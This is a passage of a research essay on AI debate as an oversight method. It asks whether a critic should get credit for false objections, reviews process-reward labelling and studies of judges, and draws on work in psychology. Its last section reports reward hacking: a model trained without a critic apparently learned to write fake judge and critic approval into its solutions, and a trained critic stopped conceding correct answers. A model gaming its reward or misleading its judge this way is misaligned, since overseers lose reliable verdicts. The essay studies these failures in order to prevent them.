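Bob's incentives also seem better than under verdict-only reward. Suppose a true objection earns 1 point, a false one loses 1, and silence earns 0. When Alice is right and Bob knows it, he stays silent and the judge remains at 0.60. Verdict-only reward also keeps him silent if Alice is likely to answer well, but it leads him to object when her chance of doing so is below one third, which on average hurts the judge. When Alice is wrong, Bob earns a point for saying so, and Alice loses one for any bluff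 she makes in reply. The drawback compared with counterfactual credit is that the judge misses a gain of up to 0.30 when Alice would have answered well.

A designer can reduce that drawback by lowering the penalty for false objections. If the penalty is $c$ instead of 1, Bob should object whenever he thinks the chance that he is right is above $c/(1+c)$. That threshold is one half when $c = 1$ and one fifth when $c = 0.25$. A low penalty keeps some of the useful mistakes Bob makes in good faith, without rewarding him for objections he knows to be false.

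### Where the marks come from

All of this assumes that the marks are right. Lightman and colleagues told their human labellers to mark a step neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A step that also made progress towards the solution was positive, and any other step was negative. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. Under these instructions, a false statement is negative regardless of what comes next.

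Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic method. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, a model continues the solution from that step $N$ times, and a program compares the resulting answers $a_j$ with the correct answer $a^*$:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

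The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step.

The two kinds of label differ on mistakes that somebody later corrects. Suppose a model has to work out how many pencils are usable when 12 boxes hold 15 pencils each and 30 of the pencils are broken. It makes a mistake and then corrects it. The model notices the mistake in five of eight continuations from that point.

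| Step | Human label | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170 | Negative | 5/8 = 0.625 | 1 |
| Checking: 120 + 60 = 180 | None, because labelling has stopped | 1 | 1 |
| 180 − 30 = 150 | None | 1 | 1 |

The same thing happens to Bob, whose false objection human labellers would mark negative. If a program restarted the debate eight times after the objection, and Alice explained the guard clause in six of them, the judge's average probability for the right answer would be (6 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.45)/8, or about 0.79. Because this is well above the 0.60 that follows silence, the objection would look like a good step.

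Sampled labels therefore bring back the dependence on later speakers that step marking was supposed to avoid. The labels depend heavily on which model writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,000 solutions with two models. The labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

The labels can still be useful for training. Wang and colleagues used them to reward a Mistral model after every step, which raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. A reward based on the whole solution raised it to 81.8%. Step labels can also be obtained without paid annotators or sampled continuations. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels grounded in a formal proof checker to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. The equivalent check for Bob's objection is to run the function on an empty list.

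### Finding errors and picking answers

Researchers use the name "process reward model" both for scorers that estimate whether a step is correct and for scorers that estimate whether the solution will succeed, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call the second kind value models and test how much the difference matters.

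They trained scorers on three sources of labels and tested them in two ways. In the first test, a scorer had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. This was measured by F1, which is high only if the scorer both catches errors and accepts correct solutions. In the second test, the scorer had to pick the best of eight solutions, and it succeeded if the chosen solution's final answer was right.

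| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Picking from eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The scorers' order reverses between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often reach right answers through wrong steps, especially on hard problems. A scorer that detects those steps will reject some solutions that the second test counts as successes. The differences on that test are small, though, and none of the three scorers beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which got 66.2%.

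The differences in finding errors are much larger, and they grow as the problems get harder. Sampled labels did better than human labels on grade-school problems (74.0 against 68.2) but far worse on olympiad problems (19.4 against 50.7). Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, the closest counterpart to Bob's objection. A scorer trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of these solutions on average, compared with 3.8% for one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels.

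They kept a solution for training only if the model judge and the sampled continuations put the first error in the same place. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting scorer found errors about as well as one trained on all the model judge's labels. In debate, this filter would discard the running example, because the judge model would label Bob's objection an error while the continuations would score it as a success. That avoids teaching the scorer something false, but it also gives the scorer no useful mistakes to learn from. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that correctness and the chance of future success could be entirely independent of each other. If so, better labelling will not make the two measures agree about Bob's objection.

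### Rewarding progress instead of truth

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that soundness is the wrong target. A model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer, and punishing them could stop it from finding the answer at all. They propose rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

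Here $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the chance that a model $\mu$, called the prover, reaches the right answer from the solution so far, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is its chance once step $a$ is added. Training adds a multiple of this progress to the usual reward for the final answer. Each step gets credit only for its own progress, so the terms don't cancel as they do in potential-based shaping.

Choosing the prover is the difficult part. If the prover is the model in training, the extra reward leads to the same updates as rewarding the final answer alone, because ordinary training already compares each step with what the model usually achieves. A very weak prover fails whatever step it starts from, and a very strong one succeeds, so their results don't separate good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues proved that the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's chances of success vary more between the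 model's possible steps, provided the prover doesn't rank those steps too differently from the model.

Bob's objection shows the same pattern. Suppose that a prover takes over Alice's part, and that the alternative to objecting is silence:

- A prover that can't answer the objection leaves the judge at 0.45 instead of 0.60, so the objection's progress is −0.15.
- A prover that explains the guard clause only when challenged raises the judge from 0.60 to 0.90, for progress of 0.30.
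- A prover that explains it anyway takes the judge to 0.85 without the objection and 0.90 with it, for progress of only 0.05.

Progress is therefore a version of counterfactual credit in which the designer chooses who speaks next. It needs a known right answer, and it would reward Bob for a false statement whenever the prover is neither strong nor weak.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics, and progress rewards raised accuracy by over 7 points more than rewards for the final answer alone. In the smaller model, training reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice for training both models, so a weak prover could help a stronger model. This is evidence against insisting that every step be true, at least when a model is exploring by itself. But Bob's objection goes to a judge who may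 be misled by it, a risk that doesn't arise when a model works in private.

### Reasoning that corrects itself

Recent models often make a mistake, notice it and recover, so researchers have had to decide how to score the steps that follow an error. Scorers trained only on steps up to the first error have little basis for judging the recovery. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on solutions with right answers, some free of errors and others with errors that were later corrected. Between the first group and the second, accuracy at recognising the solutions as correct fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for the scorer that Zhang and colleagues released, from 0.93 to 0.59 for one called Skywork, and from 0.79 to 0.27 for *Math-Shepherd*. The last result is odd, because labels based on sampled continuations should not penalise an error that is later corrected. Perhaps the model that wrote the continuations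 in 2023 rarely corrected its own errors.

Yang and colleagues added two labelling rules. Error propagation labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and error cessation labels a step right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. They had OpenAI's o1 apply the rules and trained a scorer with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million samples. Its F1 for judging individual steps was 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best alternative. It picked a correct solution from 64 candidates for 81.6% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, 3.8 percentage points more than the next best scorer.

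Some of this gain comes from getting more labels out of each solution. In a smaller comparison on the same test, a scorer trained with the new rules picked a right answer 79.2% of the time, and one trained only up to the first error did so 78.0% of the time. The second scorer also reached 79.2% when it was given extra solutions so that both had the same number of labels.

In debate, error cessation fixes the problem that the older conventions had with Alice's reply by counting it as right even though it follows a mistake. Bob's objection still counts as wrong and gets no credit for leading to Alice's reply.

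Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, go further and deliberately remove credit for elicited corrections. They sample continuations from a step, and if a model judge finds that a successful continuation explicitly corrected that step, they count it as a failure. In the pencil example, all five successes depended on correcting 170, so the label falls from 1 to 0. In one of their cases, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A scorer trained on ordinary sampled labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, while one trained on the adjusted labels gave it 42.6.

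The correction raised average F1 for finding errors from 30.4 to 44.3. Further rounds of training, in which the scorer revised labels that differed sharply from its own predictions, raised it to 57.4. In a debate, the same procedure would find that Alice's reply refutes Bob's objection and cancel the credit that counterfactual reward gives him. Xie and colleagues regard that credit as noise because they want to know whether a step is correct, but cancelling it would discard the information needed by someone who wants to know what informed the judge.

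Other papers score errors and repairs differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a solution as wrong once it contains an error, however it continues, which would count against Alice's reply too. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) estimates the chance that each step breaks sound reasoning or repairs broken reasoning, so Bob's move would be a likely break and Alice's a likely repair. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) includes a separate quality score so that it doesn't penalize meaningful detours too heavily. None of these schemes accounts for whether the break prompted the repair.

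Most of this work tests scorers on finished solutions, and a scorer that finds errors well may not be a good source of reward. Xie and colleagues did no reinforcement learning. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many step-reward designs tested, including scores from a model judge, helped with any of three model sizes on either of two datasets.

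### Can the judge do the marking?

Weak models make many mistakes when they label steps. Yang and colleagues had people check step labels from different models, and the checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's. Demski has examined how a debate judge with limited abilities should decide.

Demski argued that debaters learn little when the judge honestly rules for whichever side seems more likely to be right. Early in training, both sides argue badly, so catching one in a lie is weak evidence that the other is correct. A judge who learns that Bob was wrong about the empty list may still have no idea whether the function works. An argument that doesn't change the judge's final opinion also gets no reward, even if it was a step towards arguing well.

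In Demski's main example, the debate is about the sum of a list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. A good debater would state the total and the sum of each half. The opponent would dispute one of those halves, and they would keep splitting the disputed part until it contained only two numbers. But at the start of training, the judge has no more reason to trust a claim about half the list than a claim about the whole, so the debater gains nothing by splitting it.

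Late in training the trouble is too much trust. The debater who chooses an answer first will usually have chosen the right one, and a judge who knows this may ignore the second debater's criticism. Then nothing keeps the first debater honest. (In reply, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested yes-or-no questions with sides assigned in advance, and Demski agreed that this greatly reduces the problem.)

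Demski then considered a rule that comes close to marking each statement, under which the first debater to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is wrong after hearing the opponent's arguments, and if nobody says anything false, the judge rules honestly. At first this seemed likely to teach debaters to stay honest for longer and longer. Demski gave it up because it rewards saying as little as possible, since giving reasons offers the opponent more to attack. In an imagined debate, the first AI says that the sum is 92 and refuses to elaborate. The second says 91, with halves of 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie but won't say where the lie is. The judge can't check either total, trusts the first AI by default, and rules for it.

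The rule also works badly in the running example. If Alice explains the guard clause, the judge sees that Bob's objection was false and he loses outright. If she doesn't, the judge puts her chance of being right at 0.45, and so thinks that her opening was probably the first false statement. Bob then wins outright. With $q$ as Alice's chance of answering well, objecting is worth $1-q$ to Bob, compared with 0.40 for silence if the judge otherwise votes in proportion to the probabilities. He will object whenever $q$ is below 0.60, whereas the threshold under verdict-only reward was one third. A rule meant to punish falsehood therefore produces more false objections, because the judge can't recognise one until Alice has refuted it. (When $q$ is between one third and 0.60, these extra objections happen to help the judge.)

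Paul Christiano, who helped to devise debate, answered that the judge can rely on the debaters to challenge each other. If $N+1$ rounds remain and neither side challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of $N$ rounds. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess. Under the rules that OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, a challenge narrowed the debate to the challenged statement, with one round fewer, and the judge decided the whole debate on that statement. A debater who gives reasons then beats one who gives none, because the opponent has to either challenge the reasons or accept them.

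Under these rules, Alice would challenge the objection, the debate would turn to the empty list, and she would win by pointing to the guard clause. If she let the objection pass, the judge would assume that Bob could defend it. This gives Alice a strong reason to answer and Bob a strong reason not to object unless he is right. The drawback is that the debate never returns to whether the function works on other inputs. Christiano described a later version that returns to the original question and still penalises whoever made the indefensible claim.

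Christiano acknowledged that the assumption about unchallenged statements is false early in training. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge, and Christiano said that how much a judge can infer from that is an open research question. Demski also worried that debaters who know when the debate will end can say anything in the last round, so he would prefer it to end at random. Christiano thought that when no rounds are left, the judge should stay very uncertain about anything that isn't plausible by itself.

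### Asking instead of claiming

Bob could avoid the penalty by asking, "What happens if the list is empty?" The question states nothing false, and it could draw out the same reply from Alice, probably without first lowering the judge's estimate to 0.45. If the value of Bob's objection lies in that reply, the question seems to offer all of the benefit.

Whether Bob will ask a question depends on how questions are rewarded. Under the labels that Lightman and colleagues used, a question would be at least neutral. If neutral moves get no reward, Bob has no reason to prefer asking to silence, but if they do, he can keep gaining reward by asking harmless questions. Lightman and colleagues met a version of this problem early in their data collection, when solutions were extended one acceptable step at a time. Many got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things" but made little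 progress. Setlur and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success. The prover could succeed after almost any step, so the model learned only to rephrase the problem.

A designer could reward only questions that make progress, but somebody has to decide which ones do, and that may be hard to judge reliably. *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for models that search for information, reports an audit of its step labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added useful new information. The reasoning steps were a small part of the audit, but judging them is very similar to deciding whether Bob's question was worth asking. The reliable way to decide is to compare what Alice says with and without the question, which again requires replaying the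 debate.

Phrasing an objection as a question also causes problems. "Doesn't this fail on the empty list?" could mislead the judge as much as the original objection did. Unless the marker penalises such questions, Bob can use them to make false claims without penalty, but penalising them requires the marker to decide what each question implies.

Finally, Alice needs a reason to answer. Her opening left out the most important fact but contained nothing false, so it loses no marks when each step is judged on its own. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same gap in tasks where models act as agents. Failures there may come from missing actions or insufficient evidence, with no clearly invalid step for a scorer to find. If Alice earns the same mark for any true statement, she can answer Bob's question by saying that the function is short.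 If she is rewarded for the verdict, she can gain up to 0.30 by mentioning the guard clause instead. So turning the objection into a question preserves its value only if training also rewards Alice for convincing the judge and Bob for asking.

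## Do objections and rebuttals help the judge?

Counterfactual credit can reward Bob's false objection only because the example assumes that Alice's reply moves the judge from 0.45 to 0.90. If real judges learn little from such replies, there is little value in drawing them out, and a credit rule that ignores them would work almost as well.

### What the critic adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. One copy of the debater, the proposer, attempts a competitive programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of further speeches, the judge decides whether the solution is right. The judge sees the full problem and solution, so the critic can't help by revealing hidden evidence.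 In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table gives differences in points on a 100-point scale.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | Critic's opening minus solution alone | Verdicts that changed when rebuttals were added |
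|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 36 of 976 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 1 of 120 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 7 of 119 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 63 of 982 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 132 of 988 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. The size of the gain is less certain. For the first pair, it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and to 3.3 points with a judge as strong as the critic.

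In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. The gpt-oss judge did some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. The experiment had only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together, so it can't show which matters more. The checking rates come from a model that read the transcripts, and no person verified its labels.

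In two of the published transcripts, the answer depends on whether the code has a guard clause, and both judges got it wrong. In one, the critic correctly objected that a program fails when its input is zero. The judge dismissed the objection by describing a special case for zero that isn't in the code, and reported 99% confidence. In the other, the code was right and both debaters said so, but the judge claimed that one line corrupts the data, which the line just above it prevents. Alice's reply about the empty list wouldn't help either judge much.

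Debate helped mostly when the solution was wrong. On the three pairs that gained, moving from consultancy to debate cut the share of debates in which the judge approved a wrong solution by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. This supports having a critic but not rewarding false objections, because verdict-only reward already gives Bob a good reason to attack wrong answers.

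### What the rebuttals add

On the pairs that gained, showing the judge only the solution and the critic's opening, without the rebuttals, made no measurable difference to its performance.

Rebuttals made the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more likely to approve both right and wrong solutions, as if a confident defence were itself evidence. The share of debates in which it rejected a right solution fell from 11.4% to 7.5%, but the share in which it approved a wrong one rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, so it made about as many mistakes as before.

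*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same researchers, adds mathematics and reports gains on five of eight combinations of models and subject. Rebuttals still didn't help. For the weakest pair on mathematics, the score was 0.625 with the critic's opening and 0.575 when rebuttals were added. The comparison with consultancy also overstates the benefit of debate in some cases. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer's one-sided defence and 0.746 after a debate. Debate undid the harm from the one-sided defence, but it was no better than showing the judge the solution alone.

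One commenter objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that approves and rejects in more equal proportions, even if it guesses. The researchers replied by reporting plain accuracy, which showed smaller gains of 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code and about 11 points for each pair on puzzles. The commenter also doubted that this was debate in the usual sense, since the critic is free to agree. This matters for Bob's case because a critic that can agree seldom needs to invent a flaw. Elasky and colleagues found false objections to correct solutions in only 0.8–1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0–10.7% of the code debates. There was rarely a false objection to rebut, so an average over all debates could hide a benefit from rebuttals in the debates that had one.

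Two of those rare cases closely resemble the running example. In a puzzle, the critic worked out the right grid, then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called it an illegal colour. In a programming problem, the critic traced the code but skipped a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program prints −1 instead of 3. Both times, the proposer pointed out the mistake and the critic repeated it. These false objections drew out accurate replies, as Bob's did. The judge learns nothing about the puzzle from seeing the grid quoted again, but a judge that had also skipped the line of code could be helped by having it pointed out.

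The judges did badly when the critic was wrong. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic may not have caused the whole drop, because problems that fool a critic are probably harder for the judge too. The figures also combine false objections with flaws that the critic missed. Still, they suggest that these judges often followed the critic.

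### What a test without rebuttals can't show about training

The experiment used models that had not been trained on the verdicts, so it shows only that the judge could do without the rebuttals those models wrote. A rebuttal turn can also affect training by changing what the critic says first.

If training never included a rebuttal turn, Bob would learn to make false objections, because nobody could answer them. He would learn to stop if training did include one and Alice answered well. If that training worked perfectly, Bob's openings would contain no false objections, and the judge would do just as well when an experimenter later removed the rebuttals. The same null result could therefore occur because rebuttals were useless or because they had already taught Bob not to make false objections. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues draw no conclusions about the value of rebuttals in training.

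The result does count against one argument for rewarding Bob. If he is rewarded for what the judge learns from the reply within the same debate, the reply should improve the verdict, and on average it didn't.

### Rebuttals under selection

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection as a substitute for training that takes less compute. This method generates many candidates and favours those the judge scores highest. For each question, one model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of more than 50,000 pieces of text. A weaker judge scored the resulting debates, and the researchers measured whether the winning solutions were correct. This matters more for training than the judge's accuracy, because training only needs scores that favour right answers on average.

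On the coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone favored solutions that were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on logic puzzles, but on formal proofs written for the proof checker Lean, it lowered accuracy and made the proposer win more often. One likely explanation is that a judge that can't run the checker has to trust the proposer's claim that a proof step works.

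The main experiment used only 28 questions, ten of them coding problems. The group repeated the comparison on 30 randomly chosen questions and found the same general trends, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on the puzzles. Giving the proposer more room to think worked less well than debate on code and puzzles, but better than debate on Lean. Selecting the strongest critiques and rebuttals instead of typical ones made no detectable difference to accuracy. But the method gets noisier as selection gets stronger, so it could have missed a small effect.

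Why did rebuttals help here and not in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues? The different measures may explain some of it, but the instructions probably matter too. Arcadia Alignment's critic had to argue that every solution was wrong and could never concede. Every right solution therefore attracted a false objection, and the rebuttal had something to correct. If this is the reason, rebuttals are most valuable when the critic has to object regardless, as Bob does under a strict constant-sum reward. A designer could get some of the same benefit by letting the critic agree. (Among trained debaters, a rebuttal turn also helped when experimenters weakened the judge.)

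These critics could not reason privately before writing, so they often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. The researchers report that by then the judge had become suspicious and might ignore the real flaw. In one published example, a program uses a guessed formula for the average length of a random walk. A weak critique finds that the formula seems to fit several small cases but insists that it must fail somewhere. The judge gives the program a 0.59 chance of being right. A stronger critique finds a case where the formula gives 6 and says the answer should be 4, and the judge's figure drops to 0.

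The stronger critique is mistaken. In that case the walk starts between two end points and must visit both. The first step always reaches one of them, and getting from there to the other takes four steps on average, so the answer is 5. The formula is still wrong, so the judge's verdict was right, but the judge relied on a false statement to reach it. A scorer that marks each step for soundness would have penalised the critique that led to the right verdict.

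### Human judges

Carro and colleagues provide the best evidence that debate helps people. Their human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but this result comes from 92 of them. Each of the 92 read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that had to defend opposite statements about a scientific or technological development.

Of the 54 people who began with the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right statement abandoned it. Guessing again at random wouldn't produce such a lopsided result. But final accuracy was only 57.6%. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so that isn't clearly better than a coin toss. Consultancy didn't help the 80 people who received it. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from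 57 to 73 out of 100.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved, and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently got worse. None of three small open-weight models improved significantly, and one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The training data for most of the model judges probably included the relevant facts, so debate gave them little new information but could still persuade them to abandon a right answer.

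The study tested whole debates, so its results can't isolate the effect of a single objection. In every debate, one debater argued for something false. In consultancy, the consultant defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, but the reported accuracy combines the two. The change in accuracy between consultancy and debate therefore can't show whether the false arguments drew out anything useful or whether the true side would have done better without them.

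### Wrong dissent in human groups

Psychologists have for decades studied the related question of whether a group thinks better when one member disagrees, even mistakenly. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued that a persistent minority makes other people consider an issue from more angles, whereas a majority makes them concentrate on its own position. *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) tested this with three recorded lists of words. Participants learned which category of word other people had noticed first, and that either a minority or a majority had answered differently from the rest. Those who met a consistent minority view later recalled more of the words. The minority hadn't told them anything useful about the lists, so the benefit came from the extra thinking.

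In *Better Than Individuals?*, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) conclude from this research that dissent improves decisions and creativity even when it is wrong. It helps partly by breaking unanimity. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* recounts Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often went along with a plainly mistaken majority, but much less often if even one other person disagreed with it. This mechanism hardly applies to a debate judge, who faces one debater on each side and no majority.

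Studies of group decisions are closer to debate when the decisions have a right answer. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a choice among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Groups that began with disagreement succeeded more often, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate. This is good evidence that one mistaken view can draw out information that corrects another. However, an earlier experiment found that four-person groups split evenly between two wrong options did no better than groups that agreed.

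These people believed what they were arguing, whereas Bob may object only because training rewards him for it. Nemeth tested whether sincerity matters and describes the design in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other members of the group. Two members agreed with her that the compensation should be low. A third argued for a high figure, with the same arguments presented either as a sincere opinion or as those of a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. Participants then listed their thoughts. The sincere dissenter prompted more varied thinking, while the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. A follow-up experiment that counted and rated people's solutions also favoured sincere dissent.

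People tend to look for information that confirms what they already think. In a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement within three-person groups reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did.

None of these studies had a judge read an exchange between two advocates, and Nemeth's measured thinking and memory more than whether verdicts were correct. But identical arguments had different effects, which suggests a risk for debate. If people discount an objection because its speaker was required to make it, rewarding Bob for provoking replies could make his objections less effective once the judge knows about the reward. It is unclear whether model judges react the same way.

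### When a false objection is worth the judge's time

The evidence suggests that objections and rebuttals help the judge only when Alice's opening has left a real gap in the judge's understanding and the judge can check the reply that fills it.

The running example shows how much the gap matters. Let $c$ be the chance that Alice answers well and the judge follows her answer. If she hasn't mentioned the guard clause, the objection adds 0.30 when her reply succeeds and subtracts 0.15 when it fails, so it helps on average if $c$ is above one third. Now suppose she explained the guard clause at the start and the judge is already at 0.85. A successful reply might add only 0.05 and a failed one might still subtract 0.15, so $c$ would have to be above three quarters. The reply has to be more reliable after a better opening because it has less to add.

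Checking matters because $c$ covers only the debates in which Alice is right. A judge that believes any confident reply would have a high $c$, so false objections would appear to help it. But it would also believe her bluffs, as Qwen3-4B appears to have done when the solution was wrong. To tell whether a judge benefits from replies, an experiment has to include debates in which the solution is wrong and the reply is a bluff.

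When either requirement fails, the exchange mostly uses up attention. For the larger Qwen pair, full debates used about 60,300 tokens (the units of text that models process) per programming problem, compared with 30,600 for the version with only the critic's opening, and the extra text did not improve accuracy. A false objection can also make the judge less willing to believe the critic's next one, even if it is true.

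## What debaters trained on the verdict alone have learned

In theory, verdict-only reward leads Bob to attack wrong answers and stay silent about right ones that Alice can defend. In practice, trained critics attack wrong answers but don't learn to stay silent about right ones. The fullest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who studied whether a critic reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well.

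### Training with and without a critic

The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of training it was better at the problems than the judge.

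Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other training methods. In one, the judge voted on Alice's solution without a critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gave a rough ceiling on what the judge-based methods could achieve. Debate and the no-critic method used the answer key only to measure progress.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
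|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without one, the judge's votes matched the truth less and less, and accuracy fell even as Alice's reward rose. The stability matters more than the 2.1-point gain because a designer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

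When trained without a critic, Alice learned to invent one in the solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% nearly all of them did. One published solution counts the orders in which a secretary might type a pile of letters. In it, an imaginary Bob finds no flaws and an imaginary judge calls the logic clean. The real judge accepted Alice's answer of 128, but the correct answer is 704. Alice had wrongly assumed that the last letter would arrive before any of the afternoon's typing. Alice didn't develop this habit of impersonation when a real Bob was reading the solutions.

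Sampling several versions of a single turn affects which objections training encourages. When that turn was Bob's, training compared several critiques of the same solution, each followed by Alice's reply if the format allowed a rebuttal. This is a replay in which Bob's other possible critiques are the stand-ins. It is still verdict-only reward, because training compares the critiques by Bob's own $1-r$, not by the judge's accuracy. The training algorithm is proprietary, but algorithms of this kind generally reinforce the versions that received higher reward than the rest. If Alice is right, an objection that draws out a convincing reply will be among those that received lower reward.

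### What the critic learned

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by late in training he rarely did. One version of his instructions called him an "Honest Broker", told him to confirm correct solutions, and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure of his role. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that the solution was correct. Training produced the same behaviour under both versions.

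Bob's rewards may explain this. In this experiment he couldn't get 0.40 by staying silent, and his honest alternative to objecting was to agree with Alice. If agreement took the judge to 0.95, Bob would get 0.05, less than the 0.10 he gets for an objection that Alice answers well. Objecting would then give Bob a higher reward however likely Alice was to reply well, and the one-in-three threshold that kept him quiet would no longer apply. A neutral outcome might restore some of the value of silence, but preliminary experiments that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

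Bob mainly raised two kinds of objection. Some identified steps that Alice had skipped or claims that the solution didn't justify, and the judge found these convincing. Others quibbled with the wording of the problem, for instance that it didn't say whether the numbers were real or complex. These occasionally won a vote out of the eight, but rarely a majority.

In a published example of a good objection, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression and evaluated it at the edge of the range she had worked out. Bob pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the edge value could not occur, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one real solution there. The judge checked this and correctly ruled against Alice.

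In another example, Alice was right. The problem asked when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and Alice found both answers and separately ruled out a special case, $x=1$. Bob called her treatment of that case contradictory and said the error changed the outcome. The judge reworked the case, decided Bob had misunderstood it, and ruled for Alice. There was no rebuttal turn, so Bob's false objection couldn't draw a response from Alice. The judge answered it using material already in the solution.

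That one careful solution doesn't show that training taught Alice to deal with objections before anyone makes them, because she also had instructions to prepare for adversarial review by an opponent who would look for any omission.

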